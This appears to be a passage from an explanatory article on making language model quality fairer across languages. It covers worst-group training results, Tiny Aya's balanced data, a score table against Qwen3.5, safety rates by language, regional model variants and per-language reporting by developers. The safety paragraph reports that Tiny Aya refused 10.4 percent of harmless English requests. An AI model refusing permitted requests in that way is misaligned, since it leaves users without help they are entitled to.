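Worst-group training can increase errors, as *CTC-DRO* (2025) found in speech recognition, using languages as the groups. In one set of languages, Cantonese had the highest character error rate under ordinary training, at 66.9 percent. Plain worst-group training raised it to 105.4 percent (the rate can exceed 100 percent when a system inserts extra text) and raised the average from 19.5 to 38.8 percent. The paper's own method compares losses over matched lengths of audio and smooths the objective, which made training more stable. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) describes a similar danger with reasoning tasks, where a single worst task can dominate training.

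A gentler approach is to sample difficult languages more often without focusing only on the worst-performing ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on XLM-R, without preference tuning, and got mixed results. Compared with uniform sampling, their main method raised the average score by 1.4 points in low-resource languages absent from XLM-R's pretraining data and by 0.4 points in medium-resource languages. It lowered the score by 0.2 points in low-resource languages that were in the pretraining data, though a difference that small could be chance.

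### Tiny Aya's balance between languages

Salamanca and colleagues tried to make quality more even across languages in Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters that covers 70 languages, by balancing the data from the start. In the post-training data for the global version, English makes up 13.8 percent and every other language has between 0.9 and 1.9 percent. The team also weighted the languages when building the tokenizer. As a result, text in languages such as Khmer and Telugu takes fewer tokens than with most rival models, so answers in them take less time and computing power.

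Preference tuning plays only a small part in this design. Salamanca and colleagues used it to teach the global model its name, its supported languages and safe behavior, and kept it brief so that the model wouldn't forget what it had already learned. Tiny Aya is therefore an example of a balanced model, but it isn't evidence that preference tuning can produce one.

The scores below come from GPT-4.1, which rated answers to translated Dolly and Arena-Hard prompts from 0 to 100. The comparison model is Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, released a few weeks after Tiny Aya.

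| Language | Tiny Aya, Dolly | Qwen3.5, Dolly | Tiny Aya, Arena-Hard | Qwen3.5, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.0 | 97.9 | 72.0 | 90.8 |
| Hindi | 91.5 | 92.3 | 70.9 | 80.1 |
| Thai | 84.8 | 95.7 | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Swahili | 87.1 | 56.9 | 67.1 | 59.2 |
| Welsh | 85.4 | 52.7 | 67.0 | 55.1 |
| Yoruba | 69.6 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| Shona | 73.9 | 22.7 | 53.1 | 22.8 |
| Average of 66 languages | 86.9 | 81.1 | 67.4 | 76.7 |

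On the Dolly prompts, Tiny Aya has both the higher average and the higher score in its worst language (62.6 in Wolof, against 22.7 for Qwen3.5 in Shona). On the harder prompts, which model is better depends on the standard. Qwen3.5 leads by more than 9 points on average and scores higher in 56 of the 66 languages, but its lowest score is 22.8, compared with 49.3 for Tiny Aya.

The result changes again if fairness is judged by a minimum standard. An average rating of 5 out of 7, which the judge's rubric describes as mostly accurate and fluent with some flaws, corresponds to a score of about 67. On the harder prompts, Qwen3.5 reaches that level in 52 languages and Tiny Aya in 46. On the Dolly prompts, Tiny Aya reaches it in 64 and Qwen3.5 in about 53. Whether Tiny Aya is the fairer model depends on both the standard and what people ask.

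GPT-4.1 may be more lenient in Shona than in English, but mathematics problems with known answers show a similar pattern. On questions in African languages, Tiny Aya got 39.2 percent right, Qwen3.5 20.9 percent and Gemma 3 4B 17.6 percent. In English, Tiny Aya scored 72 percent and Gemma 92 percent. These models differ in size, data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much the balancing itself reduced English performance.

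Averages can be especially misleading about safety. Across ten languages, the older Qwen3 4B responded safely to an average of 85.8 percent of harmful prompts, not far below Tiny Aya's 91.1 percent. But in Swahili, Qwen3's rate was 1.6 percent, mostly because 91 percent of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant. Tiny Aya's lowest rate in any of the ten was 87.0 percent, although it refused 10.4 percent of harmless English requests, compared with 4.0 percent for Qwen3.

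Tiny Aya also comes in three regional variants, a practical alternative to a single model that compromises among all languages. Earth is for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The team trained models on regional groups of languages and merged each with the global model by combining their parameters. Merging restored some of the safety that regional training had weakened.

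It is unclear how much the variants help. Salamanca and colleagues report that regional models translated better from English, by an average of 5.5 points in South Asia and 1.7 in Africa on ChrF, an overlap score like ChrF++. Their per-language results don't support the South Asian figure. Across the eight South Asian languages listed for the same test, Fire averages 39.6 and the global model 40.4, and in Tamil Fire scores 30 to the global model's 37. On a second translation test, Fire leads by about one point in South Asian languages. The Fire and Water models also do significantly worse in African languages, so a user who picks the wrong variant may get worse results than with the global model.

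### What developers publish for each language

A user can apply these standards only if the developer publishes results for their language. Salamanca and colleagues report scores in 66 languages for their own model and its rivals, and they say other developers report much less. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages but evaluated it in 65. Google says Gemma 3 supports more than 140 languages but doesn't list them, so a Wolof speaker who gets a poor answer can't tell whether Wolof is supported. Alibaba says Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects, which makes thorough testing even harder.

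Even Tiny Aya's tables describe finished models and don't show what preference tuning changed in any language. Outsiders can measure that only if they also have the model from before preference tuning. Meta had not released the instruction-tuned model that preceded Llama 2 Chat, so Ryan and colleagues couldn't tell whether instruction tuning or preference tuning had caused the chat model's losses in Bengali.
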